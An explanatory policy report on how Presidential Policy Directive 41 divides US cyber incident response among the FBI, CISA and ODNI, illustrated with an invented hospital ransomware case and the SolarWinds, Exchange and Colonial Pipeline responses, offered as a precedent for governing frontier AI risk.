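# Divided federal responsibility for cybersecurity as a precedent for AI risk

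## What is divided in US cybersecurity, and why is AI compared with it?

President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) on July 26, 2016, to set out how the US government responds to cyber incidents. Lisa Monaco, his adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism, announced it that day in New York. In *Remarks by APHSCT Lisa O. Monaco at the International Conference* (2016), she said the directive would help with a question that companies and citizens kept asking: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" Many small businesses did not know, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, citing a hearing earlier that month.

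A serious attack on a hospital's computers creates at least three jobs, and Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) puts a different agency in charge of each. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads threat response, which includes finding the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means giving the hospital technical help to get its machines running again, keeping the attack from spreading, and warning others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads intelligence support, which includes working out what the intelligence agencies already know. All three work at the same time, and none is in charge of the others. In 2021 Congress added a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate policy.

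### The agencies and their powers

The FBI, part of the Justice Department, investigates computer intrusions and enforces the laws against computer crime. Its agents collect evidence that prosecutors can use to bring charges. The bureau also handles national security cases. Monaco gave this as a reason for its lead, because responders often cannot tell at the start of an incident whether they are dealing with a criminal or a foreign state.

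Homeland Security's share now falls to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends the networks of most civilian federal agencies and can issue binding directives to them. It also offers guidance to the owners of critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or health. Federal policy divides these systems into 16 sectors, including energy, water and financial services. Each sector has a sector agency, the department that works with that industry, such as the Treasury Department for finance and the Energy Department for power. When a company is attacked, its sector agency coordinates the government's effort to understand the damage to the business.

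ODNI coordinates the intelligence agencies, and its director has some authority over their budgets, tasks and information sharing. During an incident, its job is to combine many agencies' reports into one account. The National Security Agency (NSA) is one of those agencies, though it is part of the Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications and employs some of the government's strongest technical staff. Its director also commands the military's Cyber Command and oversees the security of classified and military networks. NSA leads none of the three jobs under PPD-41, even though it may know more than anyone else about a foreign attacker.

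Two bodies work from the White House. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for national security policy. Its committees bring together department heads and their deputies, its staff drafts strategy, and any power it has over departments comes from the president. The National Cyber Director, whom the Senate must confirm, advises the president on cybersecurity policy and runs an office (ONCD) of a few dozen people. Jay Clayton now holds the post on an acting basis. He was already Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's AI task force when the White House appointed him on November 23, 2026 (Geller 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*).

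In *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 23 federal entities with cybersecurity roles. Fewer would be involved in any one incident, since the count includes advisory committees and the National Science Foundation. But the number helps explain why a victim might not know where to start.

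### Leading, coordinating and commanding

Officials use the terms "command," "coordinate" and "lead agency" loosely, and much of the argument over federal cybersecurity depends on the differences between them. To command is to give an order that the other side must obey. To coordinate is to bring others together, make them share what they know and try to get their plans to fit. A lead agency is responsible for one kind of work in an incident and coordinates the others who help with it, but it cannot command them.

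The plainest official definition of coordination comes from an earlier directive by President George W. Bush, *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008). Bush created a National Cybersecurity Center and gave its director "coordination authority" over the other participating cyber organizations. The director could require them to consult but could not command them or compel them to agree. Bush similarly limited the director of the FBI, who would run the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, where several agencies pool information about cyber investigations, but could not direct those agencies' operations.

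Obama kept to this pattern in *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016). For a significant incident, agencies form a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include companies. The group does not change any agency's legal authority or chain of command, and each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless its head agrees otherwise. A lead agency can recommend further measures to an interagency committee under the NSC, and the matter can go from there as high as the president.

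Some federal officials do have the authority to direct cybersecurity. In 2008 President Bush told civilian agencies to follow Homeland Security's direction on network security, and CISA's binding directives serve a similar purpose today. The Secretary of Defense directs the defense of the Pentagon's own networks. But these powers cover the government's own computers. When the victim is a private company, federal responders under PPD-41 offer help and generally let the company decide whom to tell about the attack.

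### Directives, executive orders and statutes

A president can instruct the executive branch through several kinds of document, including executive orders and directives. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that the two have the same legal force. Either one stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a president changes it, unless its text says when it ends.

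In practice, executive orders and presidential directives differ in whether they must be made public. Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explained in FAS's *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) that an executive order almost always has to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to have legal effect. A directive does not, so a president can classify it from the start and choose who sees it. However, Richards (2021) pointed out in *Executive Orders* that the law exempts orders that bind only federal agencies and their employees from publication. Presidents sometimes use both forms at once. In one week of February 2013, Obama issued an executive order on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and a directive, PPD-21, on the security of that infrastructure more broadly.

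Neither form gives the president new authority. That authority must come from the Constitution or from Congress, Richards explained, and a later president can generally revoke what an earlier one ordered. Congress can also cancel the effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. A statute is harder to undo because repealing it takes another act of Congress.

The division among the FBI, Homeland Security and ODNI rests on a directive, so a president could change it by signing a new one. The National Cyber Director's office, by contrast, rests on a statute. Most of the AI security tasks that agencies received in June 2026 come from an executive order and a companion memorandum, both of which the next president could withdraw.

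### How agencies shared the work before 2016

Many of the pieces of PPD-41 were already in place by 2008. In a directive that year, President Bush made Homeland Security the lead agency for protecting civilian federal systems and put the Pentagon in charge of its own. He gave the FBI the joint task force and had the Director of National Intelligence analyze and integrate all the government's intelligence on cybersecurity. When an incident happened, senior officials from the agencies concerned were to meet as the National Cyber Response Coordination Group to coordinate the agencies' responses and help them share information.

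In his 2008 directive's paragraph on that group, Bush did not say which agency would lead which part of a response. That paragraph is the only one in the directive that PPD-41 expressly replaced.

Few people outside government could have looked this up, because the 2008 directive was Top Secret. NSA released it only in June 2014, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had pursued it for five years under the Freedom of Information Act. Aftergood (2014), in *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy*, noted that most of the text had been unclassified all along. Obama published PPD-41, which was meant to tell victims whom to call, on the day Monaco announced it.

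Assigning a duty also did not guarantee that anyone was equipped to do it. Monaco told the New York audience that until 2015 no single place in government had been responsible for integrating intelligence about cyber threats, although Bush had given the Director of National Intelligence that job seven years earlier. The Obama administration then set up the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center under the director, and ODNI works through this center under PPD-41. Monaco was praising the administration's own creation and may have overstated the contrast with what came before, but the delay between assigning the job and creating an office to do it is hard to dismiss.

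The best-known incident of these years was the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees. Intruders were in its network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). In March 2014 OPM learned of a breach that a third party had identified. While OPM staff responded and watched them, the intruders copied documents about the systems that held background investigations. Activity linked to the theft of the investigation records dates back to December 2013, but nobody identified it until April 2015.

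The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) reported that one breach affected about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and that a second, of background investigation records, affected 21.5 million people. The second group included 1.8 million people who had not applied for a background investigation themselves, mostly the spouses or partners of applicants. About 1.1 million of the stolen records contained fingerprints.

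Much of this was a failure to notice intruders, and a clearer list of lead agencies would not have caught them sooner. The division of work mattered more for the response to the OPM breach, which depended on who had done it and why, and both were uncertain. The Congressional Research Service explained that law enforcement might lead the response if the thieves wanted money, but that the government might turn to diplomatic or military tools if they worked for a foreign state with other aims. In 2014 the Justice Department had charged five members of China's military with hacking American companies for commercial gain. Charges over OPM looked unlikely because the theft resembled ordinary spying, which the United States handles through counterintelligence. In June 2015 the head of NSA declined to say in public who was responsible. A day later, at the same conference, the Director of National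 Intelligence named China as the leading suspect.

PPD-41 came about a year later. The law firm Hunton connected it to the OPM breach and to the hacking of more than 700,000 accounts at the Internal Revenue Service.

### Why frontier AI invites the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. It overlaps with cybersecurity partly because in 2026 frontier models became good enough at hacking to worry the officials who protect banks and power grids. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day the AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Mythos, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices.

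As with cybersecurity, no single department covers AI security. Horizon reviewed more than a dozen departments and offices with some part in it, including the NSA, CISA, the FBI, ODNI, Treasury, the NSC and the National Cyber Director, all of which also work on cybersecurity. This list could change, because it reflects that hacking was the first dangerous AI ability to attract this much attention. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar shock in biology. Many people doubt that one is coming soon, but if it does come, agencies that handle biological incidents would become more important and the cyber agencies less so.

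AI is also compared with cybersecurity because the government depends on the cooperation of private companies in both fields. Companies run much of the infrastructure that hackers attack, and companies build and hold the leading AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for instance, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers.

Crime and espionage are hard to tell apart in AI, as they were at OPM. Someone who breaks into a developer's network to steal a model might be a thief looking for a buyer or an agent of a foreign government, and the first traces could look the same. Distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, may involve no break-in. NSA now has the task of helping willing companies defend against it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, normally a tool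 for goods such as chips, to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. A single theft or leak could concern criminal investigators, intelligence officers and trade officials at once.

The government is also short of people who understand the technology. Horizon described wide agreement that the government cannot keep up with AI-enabled threats unless it recruits such people, though Horizon had a stake in this claim because it was launching a fellowship to supply them. The staffing facts it reported are stronger evidence. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director, and some of ONCD's AI staff had recently left. The agencies that would apply their cyber experience to AI therefore lacked enough staff for either field.

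These resemblances are enough to make the cybersecurity arrangement worth examining as a precedent. They leave open which parts of it could carry over to the risks of frontier AI, and which parts failed in cybersecurity or depend on features of a cyberattack that an AI incident may not share.

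## How does Presidential Policy Directive 41 divide the response to a cyber incident?

Whether any of this arrangement could carry over depends on its exact terms. Most of them are in two documents that President Obama issued together in July 2016. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) is the text of PPD-41, and its *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) describes the committees in more detail. Obama also ordered Homeland Security to write a plan for applying the terms, and the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2016) followed in December.

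### What counts as an incident

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network, or conducted through one, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks, the information on them or the equipment they control. Confidentiality is lost when a spy copies personnel files, integrity when someone alters bank balances, and availability when a hospital cannot open its patient records. An incident may also include a vulnerability, a flaw in a system or the procedures around it that an attacker could exploit, so agencies can treat a dangerous flaw as an incident before anyone has used it.

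This definition doesn't require an attacker. A faulty software update that shut down a hospital's computers would seem to fit, although the agencies handling threat response would have no attacker to pursue.

A significant cyber incident is one that is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials need not wait for the harm to occur. They can also count related incidents together, so a series of small thefts by the same spies could qualify even if no single theft would.

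An incident at a federal agency also counts as significant under PPD-41 if the agency designates it a "major incident." A 2014 law on the security of government computers requires the agency to tell Congress within seven days of identifying a major incident. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA will suggest the designation if it judges the incident serious enough, but the affected agency makes the final decision.

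PPD-41's five guiding principles and three kinds of federal work, which it calls lines of effort, apply to every cyber incident. The directive provides for lead agencies and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) only when an incident is significant.

Two of the principles are too general to have much practical effect. "Shared responsibility" means that individuals, companies and agencies all have a part in protecting the country, and "risk-based response" means that agencies should match their effort to the danger. The other three are more specific. "Respecting affected entities" means that responders protect the victim's sensitive information and generally let the victim decide whether to tell other companies and the public. If the government has a significant interest in making a statement, however, it can do so without the victim's consent, and officials need only coordinate with the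 victim "to the extent possible." "Unity of governmental effort" requires whichever agency first learns of an incident to notify the other relevant agencies quickly. "Enabling restoration and recovery" requires responders to balance investigators' needs against the victim's need to get back to work.

### The lines of effort

Obama assigned each line of effort to a department and named the unit through which it should act.

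| Line of effort | Lead agency and unit | Main tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Investigate at the victim's site, collect evidence, identify the attacker, link related incidents, find other victims, look for ways to disrupt the attack |
| Asset response | Homeland Security, through the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center | Give technical help, reduce vulnerabilities and damage, find others at risk, assess how the damage could spread through an industry or region |
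| Intelligence support | ODNI, through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Build a common picture of the threat, analyze trends, identify what the government does not know, help weaken the adversary's capabilities |

The three lines run at the same time, and some of the work overlaps. Threat and asset responders may both talk to the victim to find out what happened, explain what federal help is available, pass on what they learn and keep other agencies informed. The FBI also looks for others whom the same attacker has already hit, while Homeland Security looks for others with the same weakness as the first victim.

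This overlap is sensible, since a victim should not have to describe the incident twice. It also means that the FBI and Homeland Security will often work on the same incident with different aims. An investigator wants to preserve an infected server as evidence, while a technician wants to wipe and rebuild it. PPD-41 requires the agencies to balance these aims but contains no rule for doing so.

A fourth line of effort is the victim's own work to keep its operations going. When the victim is a federal agency, it has primary responsibility for this work, which includes handling privacy, legal liability, notices to employees, and questions from reporters and Congress. When the victim is a private company, the federal government typically stays informed but takes no other part.

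The usual leads also change for two sets of government networks. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' systems.

### Three levels of coordination

For significant incidents, PPD-41 provides for coordination in the White House, among the agencies' headquarters and at the victim's site.

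The Cyber Response Group, a White House body under the NSC, coordinates policy. The president's Cybersecurity Coordinator chaired it, but the White House later abolished that post. The annex lists the group's usual members as senior officials from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, together with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI, the Secret Service, ODNI, the CIA and NSA. The chair can invite the Federal Communications Commission when its expertise is relevant. The group meets regularly, not only in emergencies. During a significant incident, it receives updates from the agencies, settles disputes they bring to it, and plans what the government will say in public. When a decision needs more senior officials, the group sends options to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet.

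The UCG coordinates operations. Agencies create one for a particular incident, and PPD-41 provides for this in five ways:

- The NSC's Principals Committee, made up of department heads, directs it.
- The Deputies Committee directs it.
- The Cyber Response Group directs it.
- Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group request it. Sector agencies count for this purpose.
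- A significant incident affects certain owners or operators of critical infrastructure. These are the ones that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as running systems where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects. In this case the agencies must form a UCG.

A single agency cannot start one by itself, and neither can a victim.

The three lead agencies normally sit on a UCG, and a sector agency joins if the incident affects or is likely to affect its industry. Other federal agencies, state and local governments, foreign counterparts, nonprofit organizations and companies may join when needed. Under the 2016 plan, a company's participation is voluntary, and the government should invite only organizations with a significant responsibility or capability in that incident. Each organization's representative should be senior enough to commit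 its resources. Company participation is meant particularly for internet and technology firms, because they are often best placed to act across many networks at once.

The members of the Unified Coordination Group (UCG) set common priorities, share intelligence and try to keep public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a power failure, the UCG combines with the group managing those effects under the government's disaster plans.

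The directive, issued in July 2016, gave each agency that regularly attends the Cyber Response Group 90 days to write "enhanced coordination procedures," which are plans for an incident too large for the agency's normal staff. The plans identify extra people, facilities and a trained senior executive to oversee the agency's part in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG).

A Unified Coordination Group (UCG) dissolves when the threat and asset responders no longer need emergency procedures, or when one agency can handle what remains. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review of how the UCG performed. The Cyber Response Group must receive a report on the review within 30 days, and agencies must change their plans where the report shows a need.

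Local representatives of the threat and asset leads must coordinate with each other and with the victim, and they may work from the victim's offices. ODNI has no such duty in the field.

### The severity scale

The federal cybersecurity centers adopted a scale from 0 to 5 so that agencies could decide which incidents were significant. Levels 1 to 4 concern the same interests: public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

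| Level | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or of no consequence |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect these interests |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on them (public confidence no longer counts) |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminently threatens infrastructure services on a wide scale, the national government or American lives |

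An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant. Soon after Obama issued the directive, Nathaniel Gleicher, a former director for cybersecurity policy on the NSC staff, told Federal Times (2016) that the theft and release of the Democratic National Committee's emails would probably be a level 3.

Under the 2016 plan, the three units that act for the lead agencies jointly rate an incident's severity. Homeland Security and the sector agency may ask the affected industry for its view first. The ratings are judgments because the scale has no thresholds for deaths, financial losses or disabled machines. Levels 2 and 3 differ roughly in whether an incident "may" cause harm or is "likely" to. Emergency managers could misread the ratings because their disaster scale runs in the opposite direction, so a level 5 cyber incident corresponds to a level 1 disaster.

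*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a paper from the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies, makes a different criticism, that the scale measures consequences only after something bad has happened, so officials cannot use it to estimate risks or decide where to spend money on prevention. This is mostly right, although the scale does look ahead a little, because it rates the harm an incident is likely to do and can count an unexploited flaw as an incident. It helps officials decide how urgently to respond to a problem they already know about, but it would not help them compare a possible attack on hospitals with one on dams.

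### What nobody can order

The UCG cannot command the agencies in it, which keep control of their own people and equipment. Obama did not name anyone to run the group, and he added a general clause saying that nothing in the directive changes the authority agencies already have.

Responsibility is divided even over restarting a damaged government system. If an attack on one agency's network has disrupted several other agencies, the Office of Management and Budget and the leads for threat and asset response must give the network's owner a joint written recommendation on whether to turn it back on. The owner makes the decision and may ignore the recommendation.

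Companies have even more freedom, because PPD-41 does not require them to report an attack, let anyone into their networks or follow advice. A directive instructs the executive branch, so imposing duties on private companies would have needed authority from Congress. Other laws, regulations and contracts do require some companies to report attacks, and the 2016 plan includes a reminder to comply. Congress has since passed a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure, but its detailed rules were still pending in late September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

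For companies that do want help, the plan lists Homeland Security's center, the FBI, the joint task force, the sector agency, regulators and the local offices of law enforcement agencies such as the Secret Service. So the answer to Monaco's question about whom to call is any of these, and whichever one takes the call must tell the others.

Tom Kellermann, who had served on a commission that advised Obama on cybersecurity, told Dark Reading for *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* (2016) that companies needed something simpler, a "Cyber 911." He said that someone who calls 911 can get police, firefighters or an ambulance, while a company that called the FBI got only the police. This understates what PPD-41 offers, because asset response includes technical help for private victims. But the directive does not guarantee that help or set a deadline for it, and Kellermann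 was right that many companies could not recover from a major attack with their own resources.

### An invented example: ransomware at a hospital chain

At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, ransom notes on screens at a chain of nine hospitals demand money for the key to files that ransomware has encrypted. Nurses switch to paper, and managers disconnect the network and send ambulances away from two emergency rooms. The attack is already a cyber incident under PPD-41, but no federal agency knows about it.

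At 4 a.m. the hospital chain's lawyer calls the local FBI office. She could have called CISA or the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the sector agency for hospitals. PPD-41 doesn't require her to call anyone, though health privacy law may require the chain to report stolen patient records later. The FBI alerts CISA and HHS.

By 7 a.m. two FBI agents and a CISA specialist are at the chain's headquarters, questioning its technicians together. The agents want to copy the infected servers before anyone touches them, but the technicians want to start rebuilding because patients are waiting. The servers belong to the chain, so without a warrant the agents can only ask to copy them. They all agree to copy four servers and release the rest.

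At 10 a.m. the CISA specialist works out that the attackers got in through a flaw in a remote-access product that many other hospitals use. CISA wants to warn those hospitals, and the chain agrees to a warning that leaves out its name. Meanwhile, the health department counts how many intensive-care beds the region has lost.

At noon the three lead agencies' units discuss severity. The chain has postponed surgery and is still diverting ambulances, so demonstrable harm to public health is likely, and they rate the incident a 3. An official who expected patients to die could argue for a higher rating. Level 3 makes the incident significant, so the lead-agency assignments in PPD-41 take effect.

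At 2 p.m. NSA reports that a foreign intelligence service once used the server that is controlling the ransomware. ODNI's center compares this with what the FBI and CISA have found. The foreign service may be behind the attack, or criminals may have rented the same server. The FBI stays in the lead either way, so the agencies don't have to argue about whether the attack is a crime or an act of a foreign government.

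At 3 p.m. the FBI and the health department ask for a Unified Coordination Group (UCG). The agencies did not have to form one, because Homeland Security has not put this chain on its list of owners whose systems could cause a catastrophe. The annex does not list the health department as a usual member of the Cyber Response Group, but the department can join the request because it is the sector agency.

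The UCG first meets at 5 p.m., and the chain's technology chief accepts an invitation to attend. CISA wants to publish the address of the attackers' server immediately so that other hospitals can block it. The FBI wants to wait a day, because its agents are watching the server to find more victims. Neither agency can overrule the other, and nobody else at the meeting can decide for them, so they take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group.

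That group meets at 8 p.m. and compromises by agreeing to warn hospitals privately tonight and issue a public warning tomorrow. It also starts preparing options for the Deputies Committee in case the foreign service turns out to be responsible. These might include a diplomatic protest or sanctions.

At 11 p.m. the chain's board discusses whether to pay. The FBI advises against it, and a Treasury official warns that paying a group under sanctions could be illegal. The UCG has no say in the decision, and the board chooses to rebuild from backups.

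Two weeks later the hospitals are running normally and only the criminal investigation remains. The FBI can manage that alone, so the UCG dissolves and the 30-day review begins.

This invented case goes fairly well because the chain called early, which PPD-41 could not have required it to do, and because both agencies accepted a compromise.

### Is the directive still in force?

PPD-41 appears to still be in force as of December 2026. It has no expiry date, and the White House has not publicly replaced or rescinded it. A president could have changed it through a classified directive, but that would make little sense for a policy meant to tell victims and agencies who does what.

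President Donald Trump's administration has revised the policies around PPD-41 several times. In March 2025, Trump signed an executive order that shifted more responsibility for disasters and cyberattacks to the states and ordered a review of national preparedness policies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that PPD-41 was not among the policies under review.

A more direct challenge came that December, when Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that officials would re-examine PPD-41 while carrying out a new cyber strategy. They would also re-examine a classified policy on offensive cyber operations and the main policy on protecting critical infrastructure. The article cited four anonymous people familiar with the administration's plans, who cautioned that the plans could change. The strategy came out on March 6,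 2026, according to the White House's *Office of The National Cyber Director* page. An executive order accompanied it, but Defense One (2026) described that order as an effort against cybercrime and fraud. If officials did re-examine PPD-41, they have not published the result.

On June 12, 2026, Trump replaced the rules for national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinds two older policies by name, but not PPD-41, and includes a clause against reading it as an implicit change to other presidential directives. It does strengthen NSA's position on these networks. The agency's director can issue emergency directives to other agencies and recommend how to respond to incidents that affect the networks across the government.

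CISA is legally required to keep the National Cyber Incident Response Plan up to date, and CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024. That December, it released only a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (CISA, 2024).

The draft kept the lines of effort but made the details more practical. It named CISA as the lead for asset response. It applied from severity level 2, so agencies could start coordinating before an incident became significant. The members of the Cyber Response Group would rate severity by consensus, and if they disagreed, the NSC would decide. The draft also explained how to use a response fund that Congress had created after 2016. CISA would coordinate requests, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the National Cyber Director before declaring an incident serious enough to use the fund. Participation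 remained voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. Separate disaster plans still covered injuries, damaged equipment and other physical consequences.

Those disaster plans became a problem for the draft. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the draft relied on two older emergency management directives, both of which fell within the review that Trump ordered in March 2025, a month after public comment closed on February 14. In August 2025 CISA's page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still offered only the draft and the December 2016 plan. No final version has appeared since, so the 2016 plan, written before CISA existed, is still current.

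## How did the division work in real attacks?

PPD-41 gives officials much discretion, including, in most cases, over whether to form a Unified Coordination Group (UCG). In the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), Chris Jaikaran described the criteria for forming a UCG as "equivocal and inconsistently applied." He counted four publicly known UCGs. Three responded to foreign hacking: Russia's compromise of SolarWinds, China's compromise of Microsoft Exchange, and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into phone companies. The fourth prepared for cyberattacks that might result from the war in Ukraine. The government doesn't have to announce UCGs, so there may have been more.

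Many things went wrong in these and other incidents, but not all of them are evidence against dividing the work among three agencies. If nobody noticed the hackers, or nobody had the legal power to make a company act, a single agency would probably have had the same trouble. The division is more likely to have caused the problem when one agency lacked information that another held, or when agencies with different aims took a long time to decide what to do.

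### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organizations monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). They hid malicious code in Orion updates, which about 18,000 customers downloaded in 2020, and then chose a much smaller group of them to spy on. The White House eventually counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in this group.

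The security firm FireEye, not a federal agency, found the hackers in late 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network, after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. FireEye announced the theft on December 8 and said it was working with the FBI. On December 13 it published what it had learned about Orion.

CISA issued an emergency directive the same night, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect Orion by noon the next day. On December 16 the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced a UCG and divided the work as PPD-41 prescribes, with NSA in support. By January 5, 2021, all four agencies had said publicly that the hackers were probably Russian. In April the White House formally blamed the Russian service and imposed sanctions.

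The worst failure came earlier, when the hackers spent months undetected inside federal networks, including those of Homeland Security itself. CISA's intrusion detection system mostly scanned for known malicious activity, and this operation was new. The hackers also ran part of their operation from servers in the United States, where NSA has little authority to monitor networks. Merging the FBI, CISA and ODNI would not have fixed either problem.

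Better evidence of a coordination problem comes from the weeks that followed. In February 2021, Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the four agencies that the briefings they had received suggested a "disjointed and disorganized" response. They worried that important tasks outside any one agency's main role would be missed, and they asked for a clear leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, was leading the response. But the senators had not been able to tell who was in charge, even after classified briefings on the breach. Their criticism was fair, because PPD-41 had set up the group without a head.

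### Microsoft Exchange

On March 2, 2021, while the SolarWinds group was still working, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, email software that many organizations run on their own machines. Outside researchers had told the company about some of the flaws in January, so the federal response again started with a private discovery.

The flaws let hackers connect to a server from outside and install web shells, small programs that let them control it remotely. GAO explained that a web shell could keep working after the server's owner had fixed the flaws with Microsoft's update, so hackers could still have access.

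CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian agencies on March 3, and the government formed a second UCG with the same members as the first. This time the agencies also brought in several companies, and they told GAO that these companies were more involved than those in earlier groups. This made sense because only Microsoft could change Exchange. Microsoft soon released a tool that let small organizations apply a temporary fix with one click, and the White House credited the companies' involvement with speeding up its release. Neuberger announced in April that both groups were standing down.

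Many owners still had web shells on their servers. On April 13 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed them from hundreds of computers in the United States under a warrant from a federal court in Houston. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through the shell that made the server delete it. Agents did not ask the owners first, and the court let the FBI notify them afterwards. The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or search for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

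This operation is hard to classify under PPD-41. Removing malicious code from a victim's server is the kind of help that CISA leads, but the FBI did it as a search and seizure, which belongs to threat response. The FBI took this role because the Justice Department can ask a judge for a warrant, whereas CISA helps private companies that accept its help. Many of the servers' owners hadn't responded to public warnings and may not have known about the malicious code.

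The argument for the operation is that any hacker who found the web shells could have used them to break in. But the FBI entered private computers without the owners' consent, which fits poorly with PPD-41's principle of respecting the affected entity. The court's approval and the narrow command reduce this concern but do not remove it. The boundary between the responders' roles did not stop them from doing something useful.

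### What GAO learned from the two responses

GAO studied both responses by reviewing agency documents, incident reports and after-action reports, and by interviewing officials. It published the results in January 2022, when CISA and some of the affected agencies had finished responding to Exchange but were still dealing with SolarWinds.

Two of the lessons were favorable. Working with companies made the agencies' responses more efficient, and a central forum improved coordination among agencies and with the private sector. These lessons support the UCG, but they come largely from officials who took part in it. GAO did not compare the two responses with similar ones that had no UCG, and it's not obvious how anyone could.

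The unfavorable lessons seem more reliable, because the officials were describing problems in their own work. They found that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. They also could not collect all the evidence they wanted, because some agencies had preserved less data than others.

I would be inclined to blame the division for the slow sharing, but only in part.

The three lead agencies had to exchange information with one another and with every agency the hackers had reached. A single merged responder would still have had to exchange information with the hacked agencies. The data was missing because those agencies kept poor records. GAO thought a May 2021 executive order could help with both problems if agencies carried it out well.

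### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a control-room computer. The company's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted Colonial's business computers, and the company shut down the whole pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the equipment controlling the flow of fuel. It restarted the line on May 12, after drivers had emptied many filling stations.

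Colonial called the FBI within hours but did not call CISA. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee on May 11 that the FBI had brought his agency in. When Senator Rob Portman asked whether Colonial would have contacted CISA otherwise, Wales said he did not think so. CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to protect other companies, which Wales said was not surprising so early in an investigation.

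In the Colonial Pipeline attack, the division worked reasonably well at the first step, because the FBI passed on news of the attack as PPD-41 requires. But Colonial and the security firm it had hired held the technical details, and CISA could not require them to share any. This was mainly a failure of law, since a single agency without the power to demand information would also have had to wait.

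The White House then made the Energy Department the lead agency for the incident, as Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, said on May 10. PPD-41 does not name that department as a lead for any line of effort. The Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, oversees pipeline security, but by then the public emergency was a shortage of fuel, and the Energy Department knew the most about supply. Other agencies helped in ways that had little to do with computers. For example, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on truckers' working hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency waived some fuel rules.

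"Lead agency" had two meanings that week. The FBI and CISA kept their technical roles, while the Energy Department led the response to the attack's consequences. This was probably sensible, but a company or state official who had read only PPD-41 would not have predicted it. The White House convened an interagency team to manage the response, and the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether anyone also formed a Unified Coordination Group.

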